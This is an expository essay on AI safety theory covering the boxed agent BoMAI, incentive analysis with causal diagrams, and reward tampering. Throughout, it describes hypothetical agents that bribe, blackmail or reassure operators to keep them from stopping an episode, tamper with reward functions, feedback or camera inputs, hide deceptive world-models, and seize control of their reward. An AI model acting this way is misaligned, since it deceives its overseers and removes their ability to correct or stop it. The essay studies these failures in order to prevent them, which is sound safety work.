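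$$\text{action}_i \to \text{room}_i \to \text{outside world} \to \text{room}_{i+1} \to \text{reward}_{i+1}$$

The path ends at a reward that BoMAI does not count when it acts in episode $i$. The rewards it does count are final before the room can affect the outside world. If the analyst treats choosing a policy for the whole episode as one decision, the path criterion applies, and the diagram admits no control incentive on the outside world. Even a guaranteed way to seize power outside would add nothing to the current episode's reward. Cohen and colleagues conclude that any power BoMAI might seek would be limited to the box.

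If the operator leaves early, say after step 6 of 10, events in the outside world might affect the rewards for steps 7 to 10. The door rule prevents this by setting those rewards to 0 in advance. Any fixed number would prevent it equally well, but if each missing step gave a reward of 1, no strategy would get BoMAI more reward than driving the operator out at once. Since 0 is the lowest possible reward, BoMAI never gains by making him leave.

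The analysis so far concerns how rewards actually depend on the world. BoMAI acts on a learned model of that dependence, and that model could be wrong.

### Removing one feature at a time

The seal, the door rule and the restriction to current-episode reward each block a different path.

Suppose the room is not sealed and the computer has an internet connection, but everything else stays the same. During the episode, BoMAI could write to someone outside, who could then telephone the operator and bribe him to enter a high reward. This creates a causal path from BoMAI's action to the outside world, back into the room, and on to a reward in the same episode. If messages could leave the room but not enter it, an accomplice would still have to find a way to reach the operator or the computer before the episode ended.

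Without the door rule, the room would still have walls, but the operator could come and go while the episode continued. At step 3, BoMAI could persuade him to run a program on a computer at home. By step 8, the program might have found something to blackmail him with, and he would be back in the room entering rewards. The causal path runs from the action through the operator to the outside world, then back through the operator to the reward.

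The final variant keeps the room and the door rule but lets the agent also count rewards from later episodes. Those rewards become utility nodes, so the route shown in the diagram above becomes a path to utility. The operator still leaves only after the current rewards are final, but what he does outside can now increase the agent's rewards once the next episode starts.

Suppose an agent earns 0.7 in every episode by working honestly. If it instead pursues a plan to gain influence outside, the plan distracts it from its task, so it earns only 0.3 in the current episode but 1.0 in each later one. The better choice depends on how many episodes the agent counts.

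| Episodes counted | Honest work | Plan for outside influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 9.3 |

An agent that counts reward over one or two episodes does the work. Over three or more, the plan yields more reward, and over ten it yields 9.3, compared with 7 for the work.

Giving later rewards less weight is not a safe substitute for ignoring them. Suppose the agent counts an unlimited series of episodes but multiplies the reward by a further factor $\gamma$ for each episode of delay. With the figures above, the plan wins if $\gamma$ is greater than 4/7, or about 0.57, so an agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ would still do honest work. But a subtler plan might earn 0.69 in the current episode instead of 0.3, and it would then win for any $\gamma$ above about 0.03. The path disappears only when $\gamma$ is exactly 0.

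Engineers can inspect the room's walls and test its door, but it is harder to check that the agent pursues only current-episode reward, because that is a property of its objective. Whether ordinary training produces agents with such an objective is a separate question.

### What the agent can gain from the operator

The box leaves one short path from the action to the reward, through the operator's opinion. BoMAI therefore has a control incentive on that opinion. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, BoMAI gains by giving a convincing solution, and correctness helps only to the extent that the operator can recognise it.

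The door rule that protects the outside world makes this problem harder to fix. Operators can store a counterfactual oracle's answer until they know the true outcome, but BoMAI's reward has to be final before anyone tries its answer outside. If BoMAI designs a bridge, the operator has to score the design before anyone builds it. He can reward correctness directly only if he can check it inside the room, as he might for a short calculation.

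The door rule also gives BoMAI a reason to keep the operator in the room. If it expects a reward of 0.7 at each of 10 steps, it loses 2.8 in expected reward when he leaves after step 6. BoMAI would therefore gain by reassuring an operator who has become uneasy and wants to stop. The time limit caps how much it can gain this way.

Cohen and colleagues consider blackmail the more serious concern. BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator enters a high reward, and it would have no incentive to disarm the threat afterwards, since it is indifferent to the outside world. They argue that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat any threat by doing nothing once he leaves the room. They also doubt that BoMAI's most credible threat would be one of global catastrophe.

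The first reply works if the operator can do nothing. But they also allow that he might unknowingly serve as BoMAI's agent. An operator who can't tell which of his actions would carry out the threat has to discard everything he learned in the room, including the answer he came for. He also has to trust this reasoning while a very persuasive system argues against it.

### Checking answers by asking for objections

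Cohen and colleagues propose to handle deception by checking repeatedly. If people discover that one of BoMAI's convincing solutions was faulty, a team that now understands the problem better enters the room and hears a second solution. One episode later, they ask BoMAI to argue as strongly as it can that the second solution won't work. If the argument persuades them, they have learned something that helps them judge the next proposal, and the process repeats. The procedure borrows from AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Cohen and colleagues think this trial and error is acceptable because a deceptive BoMAI has no goals outside the room, so its failures are not dangerous.

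Rewarding BoMAI only for the current episode helps when it argues against its own earlier proposal. The reward for that proposal is already final, so BoMAI has no reason to protect it. An agent that counted rewards across episodes might earn more by criticizing its own proposals less harshly.

But BoMAI earns reward for arguing convincingly that the proposal will fail, even if the proposal is sound. Suppose half of all proposals are flawed, and BoMAI convinces the team of a flaw 90% of the time when there is one and 30% of the time when there is none. A convinced team should then put the chance of a flaw at $0.45/(0.45+0.15)$, or 75%. If BoMAI also succeeds 90% of the time with sound proposals, the chance stays at 50% and the team has learned nothing. The value of the check therefore depends on the gap between these two success rates. A more capable BoMAI might find real flaws more often,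 but it might also invent more convincing false ones.

The procedure also starts only after people have discovered a fault, probably by using the solution. That is tolerable for a computer program that crashes in testing, but much less so for a medicine whose side effects take ten years to appear, even though BoMAI had no incentive to cause them.

In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) offer two variants meant to produce correct answers rather than convincing ones. The first puts two debaters in the same sealed room. The operator asks a yes-or-no question, reads their exchange and decides. One debater earns reward if he decides "yes" and the other if he decides "no". Both lose if the door opens before the debate ends, so neither can gain, as it could in an ordinary debate, by acquiring power outside and using it to decide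 the outcome.

This improves on the one-agent procedure because each debater now gains by exposing the other's false claims before the operator decides. Both debaters still have a control incentive on the operator's opinion, but in opposite directions. Whether the truth wins depends on the premise behind AI debate, that convincing but incorrect arguments are rarer when an intelligent adversary is looking for holes in them. The sealed room does not make this premise true and only removes the incentive to win by means other than argument.

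The second variant drops the operator's reward and scores his forecasts instead. At the end of each episode he reads a description of a possible event and enters the probability $c$ that it will happen. The system's objective is the expected value of $\log c$ if the event happens and $\log(1-c)$ if it doesn't. The system estimates the event's likelihood from a log of earlier events and their outcomes. It predicts how the log will continue as if its own actions had no effect on the log, so it has no incentive to rig the outcomes.

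The objective is a proper scoring rule applied to the operator's forecast, so the system's expected score is highest when he adopts its own estimate, and exaggerating lowers it. If the system puts the chance of an event at 80%, its expected score is −0.50 in natural logarithms when he agrees, but −0.69 when he says 50% and −0.93 when he says 99%. This improves on rewarding whatever convinces him, but the rule scores only his forecast, so a false argument that leaves him at 80% scores as well as a true one. The variant still needs the sealed room because without it, as Cohen and colleagues note, the system would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better forecaster.

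### Effects that nothing rewards

The operator eventually leaves the room with an answer and may act on it, so the diagram still has an arrow from the room to the outside world. BoMAI's text can therefore change the world, even though BoMAI has no control incentive to do so. Carey uses the broader term "impact incentive" for a tendency to influence a variable, whether as a means to utility or as a side effect.

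Suppose the operator asks for a cheap pesticide, and BoMAI has two recipes. The first strongly impresses him and earns 0.9, but it will poison rivers once farmers use it. The second is harmless and earns 0.8. BoMAI prints the first. The test for a control incentive on the rivers keeps the first recipe on the screen but gives the rivers the state they would have had under the second. The rivers are then clean and the reward is still 0.9, so there is no control incentive. BoMAI's choice still poisons the rivers, and an impact incentive is meant to capture this influence.

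An agent that isn't aiming at the outside world would probably not often cause something as elaborate as a takeover by accident, because a takeover needs many steps to go right. There is less reason to expect harm to be rare when it comes with the operator's approval. BoMAI has an incentive to shape the operator's opinions, and he keeps those opinions when he leaves the room. If the surest way to a high reward is to make him wildly enthusiastic about a project, he will leave with that enthusiasm and may start spending money on it. This is the proxy problem again, because an incentive on the operator's opinion can lead to the same choice of text as an incentive on what he does later.

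Indifference also gives no protection when two options yield the same reward. If a plan for outside influence yielded a reward of 0.7 in the current episode, as honest work does, BoMAI would have no reason to prefer either. Cohen and colleagues specify that it breaks such ties arbitrarily, so it might carry out the plan.

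## What a boxed agent must believe about its reward

BoMAI plans with its learned world-model, so both that model and the diagram of its room must lack a path from an action through the outside world to a current reward. The model could contain such a path even if the diagram doesn't. Cohen and colleagues identified this gap in their own argument and designed BoMAI's learning method to close it.

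### Two models that fit the same record

By the time the door opens, the rewards for the episode are final, but they exist only as entries in a computer's memory, which can change. The reward for a step can therefore be understood as either the number the operator enters (the operator model) or the number a certain memory cell holds at some later date (the memory model). As long as nobody tampers with the cell, the two numbers are equal, so both models fit BoMAI's whole history equally well.

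The models disagree about actions BoMAI hasn't tried. Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.7. BoMAI could instead spend the episode tricking the operator into starting a process, once he has left the room, that ends by writing a 1 into the cell. The trick takes time away from the task, so the operator enters only 0.3. The operator model predicts a reward of 0.3 for this plan, but the memory model predicts 1, by this route:

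$$\text{action}_i \to \text{room}_i \to \text{outside world} \to \text{memory cell} \to \text{reward}_i$$

Here the path ends at a reward that BoMAI does count. An agent that planned with the memory model would choose the trick.

BoMAI cannot learn which model is right from more experience of honest work. Cohen and colleagues proved that its predictions become accurate "on-policy", meaning for the actions it takes, but both models can be accurate in that sense. Only an attempt at tampering would show which model is right, and the design is supposed to prevent such attempts. Cohen and colleagues conclude more generally that good properties of a causal influence diagram do not by themselves show that an agent in the situation it describes will behave well.

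### The most probable model

BoMAI learns by Bayes' rule. It starts with a large set of world-models and gives each a prior weight $w$. After each step, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. At the start of each episode, it takes the most probable model and follows the policy with the highest expected reward for that episode under that model.

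Write $A$ for the operator model, $B$ for the memory model and $h$ for the history so far. Then

$$\frac{w(A\mid h)}{w(B\mid h)}=\frac{w(A)}{w(B)}\times\frac{P_A(h)}{P_B(h)}$$

The last factor stays at 1 as long as the two models make the same predictions about what BoMAI does. The model that starts with the larger weight keeps the larger weight, so the designers have to choose a prior that gives it to the operator model.

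### A price on memory

To make the set of models large enough to include the true environment, Cohen and colleagues use Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes by following a finite table of rules. Each machine takes in BoMAI's actions and some random bits, and puts out observations and rewards. It alternates between two phases:

1. During an episode, the machine reads actions and writes observations and rewards. For its working it has only a short tape of $\ell$ cells.
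2. Between episodes, the machine can also use an unlimited tape, but it cannot write any observations or rewards.

The operator model suits this arrangement because it can treat the outside world as frozen during the episode and compute afterwards what happened there. The room can be in only finitely many states, so a finite tape is enough to predict events inside it. The memory model has to write each reward during the episode, but that reward depends on what the operator will do after he leaves and what will then happen to the computer, so the model has to fit this forecast onto the short tape as well.

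The prior then gives less weight to machines that use more memory. The weight of the $k$-th machine with $\ell$ cells is proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where the designers choose $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Each extra cell multiplies the weight by $\beta$. If the memory model needs ten more cells than the operator model, the odds in favour of the operator model are $\beta^{-10}$ to 1.

The weight may also depend on the machine's table of rules, and this dependence could favour the memory model. The last row of the table below covers the case where it does so by 100,000 to 1.

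| | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Odds from ten extra cells | 1,024 to 1 for the operator model | 10 billion to 1 for the operator model |
| Odds after the memory model's advantage of 100,000 to 1 | about 98 to 1 for the memory model | 100,000 to 1 for the operator model |

With $\beta = 0.5$, BoMAI would plan with the memory model, and no amount of honest work would change that.

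### Benign models and the main theorem

To prove anything about all such models at once, Cohen and colleagues need a test for whether a model's rewards depend on the outside world. A Turing machine has no labelled part for the outside world, so they compare its output with real events. They define a feature as any quantity between 0 and 1 that is determined by the state of the real world. A world-model *models* a feature if its reward has the same probability distribution as the feature would have in reality, at every step and for every sequence of actions. Maximising reward in the model is then the same as maximising the feature in the world.

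A world-model is *benign* if it models a feature whose value in episode $i$ does not depend on any outside event affected by BoMAI's actions in that episode. The operator model is benign because it models the number the operator enters. The memory model is not, because its reward for the trick depends on what happens outside. A model whose rewards match no real feature is also not benign.

The proof has two main ingredients. The first is a lemma about memory. Let $\mu$ be a perfectly accurate model, let $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ be the most probable model at the start of episode $i$, and let Space be the number of cells a model has on its short tape. Then, whatever policy $\pi$ chooses the actions,

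$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}\ \inf_{\pi}\ P^{\pi}_{\mu}\big[\exists i_0\ \forall i>i_0:\ \mathrm{Space}(\hat\nu^{(i)})\le \mathrm{Space}(\mu)\big]=1$$

A small enough $\beta$ makes it as likely as one wants that BoMAI eventually stops using models with more memory than $\mu$. To prove this, Cohen and colleagues combine all the models with more memory into one weighted average. By an earlier theorem of Hutter's, the chance that this average infinitely often fits the history at least $c$ times as well as the true environment $\mu$ does is at most $1/c$. A small enough $\beta$ gives $\mu$ more than $c$ times the initial weight of those models combined, so the chance that BoMAI returns to them infinitely often is below $1/c$.

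The second ingredient is the Space Requirements Assumption, which says that any model that is accurate enough on-policy but not benign uses more memory than $\mu$. "Accurate enough" means that, given BoMAI's policy, the model's probability for any future event differs from the true one by at most some small $\varepsilon$. The reasoning is that an accurate model has to represent the room anyway, and representing outside events takes extra space.

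From these, Cohen and colleagues derive the Eventual Benignity theorem. As $\beta$ goes to 0, the probability that BoMAI uses only benign models from some episode onward goes to 1. The argument is short:

1. With probability 1, the most probable model eventually becomes accurate enough on-policy.
2. By the assumption, an accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than $\mu$.
3. By the lemma, with probability close to 1, the most probable model eventually uses no more memory than $\mu$.
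4. Once all three hold, a most probable model that was not benign would have to use both more memory than $\mu$ and no more than $\mu$, which is impossible.

Two further theorems concern performance. The probability that the human mentor chooses the actions in an episode is proportional, up to a maximum of 1, to how much BoMAI expects to learn about the world and the mentor's policy. Cohen and colleagues proved that the squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum, because BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn. The mentor could still be called on indefinitely, since probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would meet this condition. The second theorem is that BoMAI eventually does at least as well as the mentor, because it comes to predict accurately the results of both its own policy and the mentor's, and it picks the one with the higher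 predicted reward. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a 2019 forum post that opened a draft of the paper to public criticism, Cohen explained that a person does the exploring because an agent driven by its own curiosity would have to try catastrophic actions to find out how much reward they bring.

### Before the limit

The main theorem doesn't bound how long BoMAI takes to become safe. Until it does, its most probable model may not be benign, and a single successful plan for outside power could do lasting harm. When Wei Dai asked for a bound on this time, Cohen replied that he had not yet thought it through carefully. The published paper gives an informal argument instead. BoMAI should learn very early, perhaps in the mentor's episodes, that it gets no more reward once the door opens. It should learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.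 But learning this doesn't rule out the memory model, in which later tampering changes rewards from before the door opened.

Christiano raised a related objection to the draft, which had its own way of excluding memory models. He argued that a theorem about the limit did not need one. Each time BoMAI acts because a false model predicts reward, the prediction fails and the model loses weight, so this can happen only finitely often if the computer's memory stays intact. Cohen answered that he wanted a proof that BoMAI becomes safe without first trying the dangerous plans. Christiano thought this went beyond what the theorem established, and that other false models could still cause problems in the meantime.

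The required penalty is also extreme. Suppose a machine's rules and its memory limit contribute separate factors to the prior, and the rules behind $\mu$ have a share $p$ of the weight. Then the ratio of $\mu$'s weight to the combined weight of all models with more memory is $p(1-\beta)/\beta$. This ratio must exceed 100 to keep the lemma's chance of failure below 1%. If $p$ were one in a million, $\beta$ would have to be slightly less than $10^{-8}$. The rules behind $\mu$ have to describe the whole world, so $p$ could be far smaller, and nobody knows its value in advance.

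A severe penalty also slows learning. Suppose an accurate model needs 1,000 more cells than a crude one, and each episode doubles the odds in its favour. The two models become equally probable after 1,000 episodes at $\beta = 0.5$, after about 3,300 at $\beta = 0.1$, and after about 26,600 at $\beta = 10^{-8}$. Cohen proposed starting with a low value for the draft's version of $\beta$ and gradually raising it. Wei Dai pointed out that this is safe only if BoMAI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous, and if its operators know where to stop.

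BoMAI is far too demanding to run, but Cohen and colleagues hope its safety features will carry over to practical systems. Christiano cautioned that if an algorithm becomes safe only by becoming hopelessly uncompetitive, its behaviour in the limit is a poor guide to its behaviour in finite time. Another commenter asked how BoMAI would avoid running simulations that contain suffering, and Cohen agreed that nothing in the design prevents it.

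### Does a larger world take more memory?

Cohen and colleagues tested a loose form of the Space Requirements Assumption, that a model of a larger environment needs more memory. They used the public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of small control tasks for reinforcement learners. For each of ten tasks, they picked the neural-network agent with the least memory among those that scored above the median. They measured memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer, and environment size by the number of variables in the environment's state.

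Tasks with more state variables generally needed more memory. A task with 2 variables needed a layer of 20 units, and the two largest tasks, with 24 variables each, needed 400 and 1,600. The increase was uneven, since a task with 3 variables needed only 8 units, and one with 11 needed 64, the same as a task with 6. Cohen and colleagues present this as a sign that one can test the assumption, and do not claim to have settled it.

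The evidence is weak for this purpose. These networks choose actions, and their width need not reflect what a predictive model of the same task would require. Their builders also had little reason to save memory. The relevant comparison is between an environment and a larger one that contains it, as the world contains the room, but Cohen and colleagues found no existing data on that.

David Krueger's objection to the draft also bears on the assumption. The draft penalised computing time instead of memory and assumed that simulating the outside world during an episode would waste time. Krueger doubted this, because an operator deciding what to enter thinks about what will happen after the episode. A model that predicts the operator may have to represent those thoughts, and could then reuse them to predict the outside world with little extra computation. Cohen replied that the operator wouldn't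 imagine everything outside that matters for later episodes, so the model would still need some extra computation. The same objection and reply apply to memory, and the extra memory needed could be small.

The other objection was that a model could save computation by being wrong about actions BoMAI never takes. It could predict zero reward for most actions without simulating them, and so steer BoMAI towards the rest. Cohen answered that only the computation for actions BoMAI takes counted towards the time penalty. This answer is harder to apply to memory, because a machine's short tape has a fixed length that must be enough for every action. The accurate model $\mu$ therefore needs enough cells for the most demanding actions, while a false model that is accurate only for the actions BoMAI takes might need fewer.

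### Models that contain reasoners

Christiano found a serious flaw in the draft's prior. The prior penalised a model for slow predictions and for the length of the shortest program that could generate it, but not for that program's running time. The program could therefore compute the right predictions in advance for every possible sequence of actions over a vast number of episodes and store them in a table. Looking them up would be quick, and the program would be only slightly longer. Christiano calculated that the time penalty would have no effect until after an unimaginably large number of episodes. Cohen accepted the point and changed the prior.

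Wei Dai won $120, the largest prize Cohen had offered for comments, for raising a different worry. A short program could simulate a simple universe in which intelligent aliens evolve. The aliens might realise that someone was using their universe to make predictions and want to influence that person's world. They could predict BoMAI's operator accurately until their universe became the most probable model, then issue false predictions that led BoMAI to serve their ends.

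Cohen argued that a program that predicts well and later deceives has to be longer or slower than one that only predicts well. Wei Dai and Christiano thought it might be shorter, because the best shortcuts for predicting a human may take many bits to write down, while a reasoner that would discover them may take few. Cohen eventually estimated a chance of perhaps one in five that deceptive models would come to dominate under the draft's prior, and conceded that this was very high. BoMAI reduces the risk by planning with only one model, so a deceptive program has to have the most weight to have any effect. In an agent that averages over its models, many such programs could together affect its behavior even with a small share of the weight.

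The published prior does not clearly remove this problem. It penalizes memory use during an episode, but a model can do any amount of computation between episodes without penalty, and simulated reasoners could do most of their planning then. Such a model is not benign, so the main theorem implies that it is eventually excluded if the Space Requirements Assumption holds for it.

### The 2021 revision

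The 2020 paper left open how a model's weight depends on its table of rules, and this allowed a model to hide memory there. A Turing machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states, and it can use them to store information. A machine with 1,024 times as many states can remember as much as one with ten extra cells. In the 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues count both:

$$\mathrm{Space}=\ell+\log_2 S_k,\qquad w\propto\frac{\beta^{\,\mathrm{Space}}}{S_k^2\,N_{S_k}}$$

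Here $S_k$ is the number of states of machine $k$, and $N_{S_k}$ is the number of machines with that many states. The prior now penalizes doubling the number of states at least as much as adding a cell. Cohen and colleagues also proved that this prior has finite uncertainty, which the theorem on the mentor requires. The main theorem, the Space Requirements Assumption and the evidence from OpenAI Gym remain.

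### Agents without a box

The true model of reward is the safe one for BoMAI, but it is dangerous for an agent that has no box and is not limited to the current episode. The 2021 paper makes this argument about AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment. One of these hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. Since this is true, AIXI will probably come to believe it. If some policy would let AIXI take and keep control of the key, AIXI will find and follow that policy.

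Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) generalise the argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to an agent as reward. The agent can suppose that its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Both hypotheses fit the data, but the agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a higher number in front of the camera. It receives the number on the paper as reward, which supports the second hypothesis. The agent then gains by controlling what the camera sees and stopping anyone who might interfere.

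The conclusion assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses, and that it rationally weighs the benefits and drawbacks of testing them. It also assumes that the agent doesn't start with a strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended, and that the test has only minor drawbacks. Finally, taking control of its reward must be possible, and the agent must be able to overcome the people who would try to stop it.

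BoMAI is designed to violate some of these assumptions. Its prior is deliberately biased against models in which outside events determine current reward. It also has little reason to run the test, because if the operator model is right, the test would reduce its current reward, and anything it learned would help only in later episodes.

One commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* rejected an earlier form of the general claim, citing attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve other goals. The commenter held that this method yields a reward maximiser that does not seek power. Cohen replied that he had meant only algorithms proven to be generally intelligent, essentially AIXI and a few relatives. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner disputes a more basic premise. He argues that reward in training reinforces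 whatever computations led to it, and that the resulting agent need not have reward as its goal. Such an agent might understand that its reward comes through the camera and still not want to cover the lens.

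## How reward tampering is represented in a diagram

An agent that holds a sheet of paper in front of its reward camera gets more reward without improving anything its designers care about. A standard Markov decision process cannot express what is wrong with this. It consists of states, actions, a transition function $T(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function $R(s)$ that assigns each state a number. In its causal diagram, the action $A_1$ affects the next state $S_2$, and $S_2$ determines the reward $R_2$. The reward function is the rule attached to the arrow from $S_2$ to $R_2$, not a node, so no action can change it.

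Making the agent uncertain about the reward function isn't enough to represent tampering. The analyst adds a node for the function's unknown parameters, with an arrow from it to every reward but none into it, so the agent can learn the parameters but can't change them. In reality, as Everitt and colleagues point out, a physical system computes the reward, and that system is a modifiable part of the world.

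The state could include the computer that calculates the reward. Each state would then describe both that computer's settings and the rest of the world, and the model would correctly predict that an agent might change the settings. But the model would not distinguish tampering with the settings from doing the task, because each is a move to a state with a higher reward.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019; revised in 2021 with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna) gives the reward process its own nodes in the diagram. An agent that tampers earns reward by changing its objective to fit the world, rather than changing the world, as an agent normally does. Reward-function tampering changes the implemented reward function or the feedback that trains it, while reward-input tampering corrupts the information the function receives. The 2021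 version extends the standard decision process separately for each type.

### A reward function that actions can change

To represent reward-function tampering, let $\Theta^R_t$ be the parameters of the implemented reward function at step $t$, and let $\Theta^R_*$ be the parameters of the intended one, which stay fixed. The same state can then have two different rewards:

$$R_t = R(S_t;\Theta^R_t), \qquad R^*_t = R(S_t;\Theta^R_*)$$

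The agent receives and maximises the observed reward $R_t$. The intended reward $R^*_t$ measures how well the agent does the task. The implemented parameters of the reward function can change at every step. The probability of each new setting depends on the current setting and the state. It also depends on the agent's action, because the agent may interfere with the reward function, and on the intended parameters, because a user may correct the function.

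The diagram now has two short paths from the first action to the next reward:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$$

The user wants the agent to earn reward through the state, because she benefits from the state of the world and rarely from the parameters themselves. But the path through $\Theta^R_2$ also satisfies the path criterion, so the diagram admits a control incentive on the implemented reward function. A change to the parameters can last because $\Theta^R_3$ depends on $\Theta^R_2$, so a single act of tampering may raise every later reward. The incentive disappears if the implemented function already gives every state the maximum reward.

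In their 2019 version, Everitt and Hutter add a condition to the path criterion for agents that act repeatedly. If every path from a variable to a reward passes through one of the agent's later actions, the agent can gain from that variable only by learning from it. They count this as an incentive for better information rather than for tampering. The arrow from $\Theta^R_2$ to $R_2$ bypasses the agent's later actions, so it indicates a possible incentive to tamper.

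### The rocks-and-diamonds grid

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the problem with a small grid in which an agent pushes objects from tile to tile. The agent starts in the top row with a wall to its right and the user on the tile below. It can leave by walking over the user's tile or by stepping left and going around. The goal area is in the top right corner. A diamond and a rock lie side by side in the middle row, and a second rock lies at the right-hand edge, one row further down. On the left-hand edge, near the bottom, are two tiles that control the reward function, one for rocks and one for diamonds. The observed reward at each step is

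$$R_t=\Theta^R_{\text{diamond},t}\times(\text{diamonds in goal area})+\Theta^R_{\text{rock},t}\times(\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Each parameter is either +1 or −1, and flips when the agent stands on its tile. Visiting the user sets both parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The intended task is therefore to bring the diamond to the goal area and keep the rocks out. The initial values are reversed, so the reward function rewards rocks and penalises diamonds until the agent visits the user.

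The table compares three strategies once the objects are in place.

| Strategy | Diamond parameter | Rock parameter | In the goal area | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user and gather the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user and gather the rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Set both parameters to +1 and gather everything | +1 | +1 | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | −1 |

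An optimal standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and gathers everything, provided the episode is long enough to make the extra walking worthwhile. It can set them this way by avoiding the user and stepping on the diamond tile, or by visiting the user, accepting the correction, and then stepping on the rock tile. The user's correction gives no lasting protection because the agent can undo the half that lowers its reward.

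A path shows only that an incentive is possible, but the nested counterfactual confirms that this agent has one. Here the agent's whole policy counts as a single decision, and the alternative is to visit the user and gather only the diamond. If only the parameters had responded to that alternative, they would be +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, and all three objects would still be in the goal area. The observed reward per step would then be $1-2=-1$ instead of 3.

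### Feedback that trains the reward function

Designers often can't write down a good reward function in advance. In reward modelling, a user gives feedback on the agent's behaviour, and a learning program uses it to keep updating the reward function. When the agent finds a way to earn reward without doing the task, the user can object, and the function improves. But the agent may be able to influence the feedback, either by stopping the user from responding while it exploits a flaw or by manipulating her into approving of something she wouldn't otherwise want. The 2019 version treats this feedback tampering as a separate problem, while the 2021 version models the user's updates as changes to the implemented reward function.

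Everitt and Hutter give a numerical example with two sources of feedback. An expert truthfully reports whether the user wants rocks or diamonds, and a fool always says "rock". The user wants diamonds, and the expert has already said so. The agent has two actions left. With each, it can ask the expert or the fool, collect a rock (which always succeeds), or look for a diamond (which succeeds one time in four). It gets a reward of 1 whenever it gathers the object named in the latest feedback.

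Looking for a diamond twice has an expected reward of $0.25+0.25=0.5$. Asking the fool and then collecting a rock has a certain reward of 1, so a standard agent asks the fool. If $D_2$ is the feedback it receives, the path is

$$A_1\to S_2\to D_2\to R_3$$

The agent has chosen the adviser whose answer makes its work easier, without hacking anything or deceiving anyone. Securing the program that computes the reward would therefore not prevent this kind of tampering.

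### Corrupting what the reward function sees

So far the reward function has had direct access to the state of the world. A real one has to rely on a camera, a GPS receiver or some other source of information. Everitt and Hutter represent this with an observation $O_t$ between the state and the reward:

$$O_t=O(S_t;\Theta^O_t)$$

The parameter $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the features that matter for the task show up in the observation. In the simplest case the reward depends only on the current observation, though it may depend on the whole history of actions and observations. Tampering is now possible along the path

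$$A_1\to\Theta^O_2\to O_2\to R_2$$

For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. The program that checks for arrival still works as designed, but its input is false.

The definition refers to features that matter for the task because tampering may leave a camera's relation to the world as a whole unchanged. If a photograph is glued in front of a camera, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, but the positions of the diamonds no longer determine where diamonds appear in the image. This relationship also changes in normal use, such as when a robot turns its head, so Everitt and Hutter count a change as tampering only when the agent pushes the relationship outside the range its designers intended.

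An agent that shares a camera with its reward function has a reason not to tamper with it, because covering the lens with a picture of success may leave the agent unable to see well enough to earn further reward. The diagram represents this reason as a path from the observation through the agent's next action to a later reward. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can tamper with that camera without losing its own view, so the net incentive to tamper is stronger.

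A second version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid shows how an agent can gain reward from such tampering. The grid contains one diamond and one rock, and the agent sees only four tiles, above and to the right of its position. The reward function counts the diamonds in the latest observation of the goal area. Two tiles in the bottom row alter the observations. Each visit to the first adds a fake diamond to one of the four visible tiles, and each visit to the second adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth, they all disappear.

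An honest agent can push the diamond into the goal area in two moves, one up and one to the right. But an agent that maximises observed reward first collects four fake diamonds and then moves to where its four visible tiles cover the goal area. The reward function then counts four diamonds in the goal area, even if the real one has never moved.

In this grid the reward function is correct and nobody has altered it, so protecting it does not help. The two kinds of tampering also differ in how easy they are to study. A reward function takes a string of data as input, so a designer or the agent itself can run it on any input. The link from the world to the camera takes a state of the world, which is much harder to supply at will. An agent that judges imagined futures with its current reward function can still gain by faking the observations in those futures.

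### The delusion box

The idea of an agent that takes over its own inputs goes back at least to 2011, when Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, described an imaginary device called the delusion box. It sits between the world and the agent. If the world produces the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

$$o_t=d(a_t,o^e_t)$$

where $d$ is a program that the agent supplies as part of its action $a_t$. At first the program passes every observation through unchanged. In this model the reward is a number between 0 and 1 inside the observation, so a reinforcement learner can program the box to report a reward of 1 forever.

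The agent has to find the box's existence likely enough. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to having a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it has one and doesn't use it. Using the box is worth more than $P$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even if the agent would earn the maximum reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

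$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work will use the box by the time $P$ exceeds two thirds, while one that expects 0.9 may not use it until $P$ is about 0.91.

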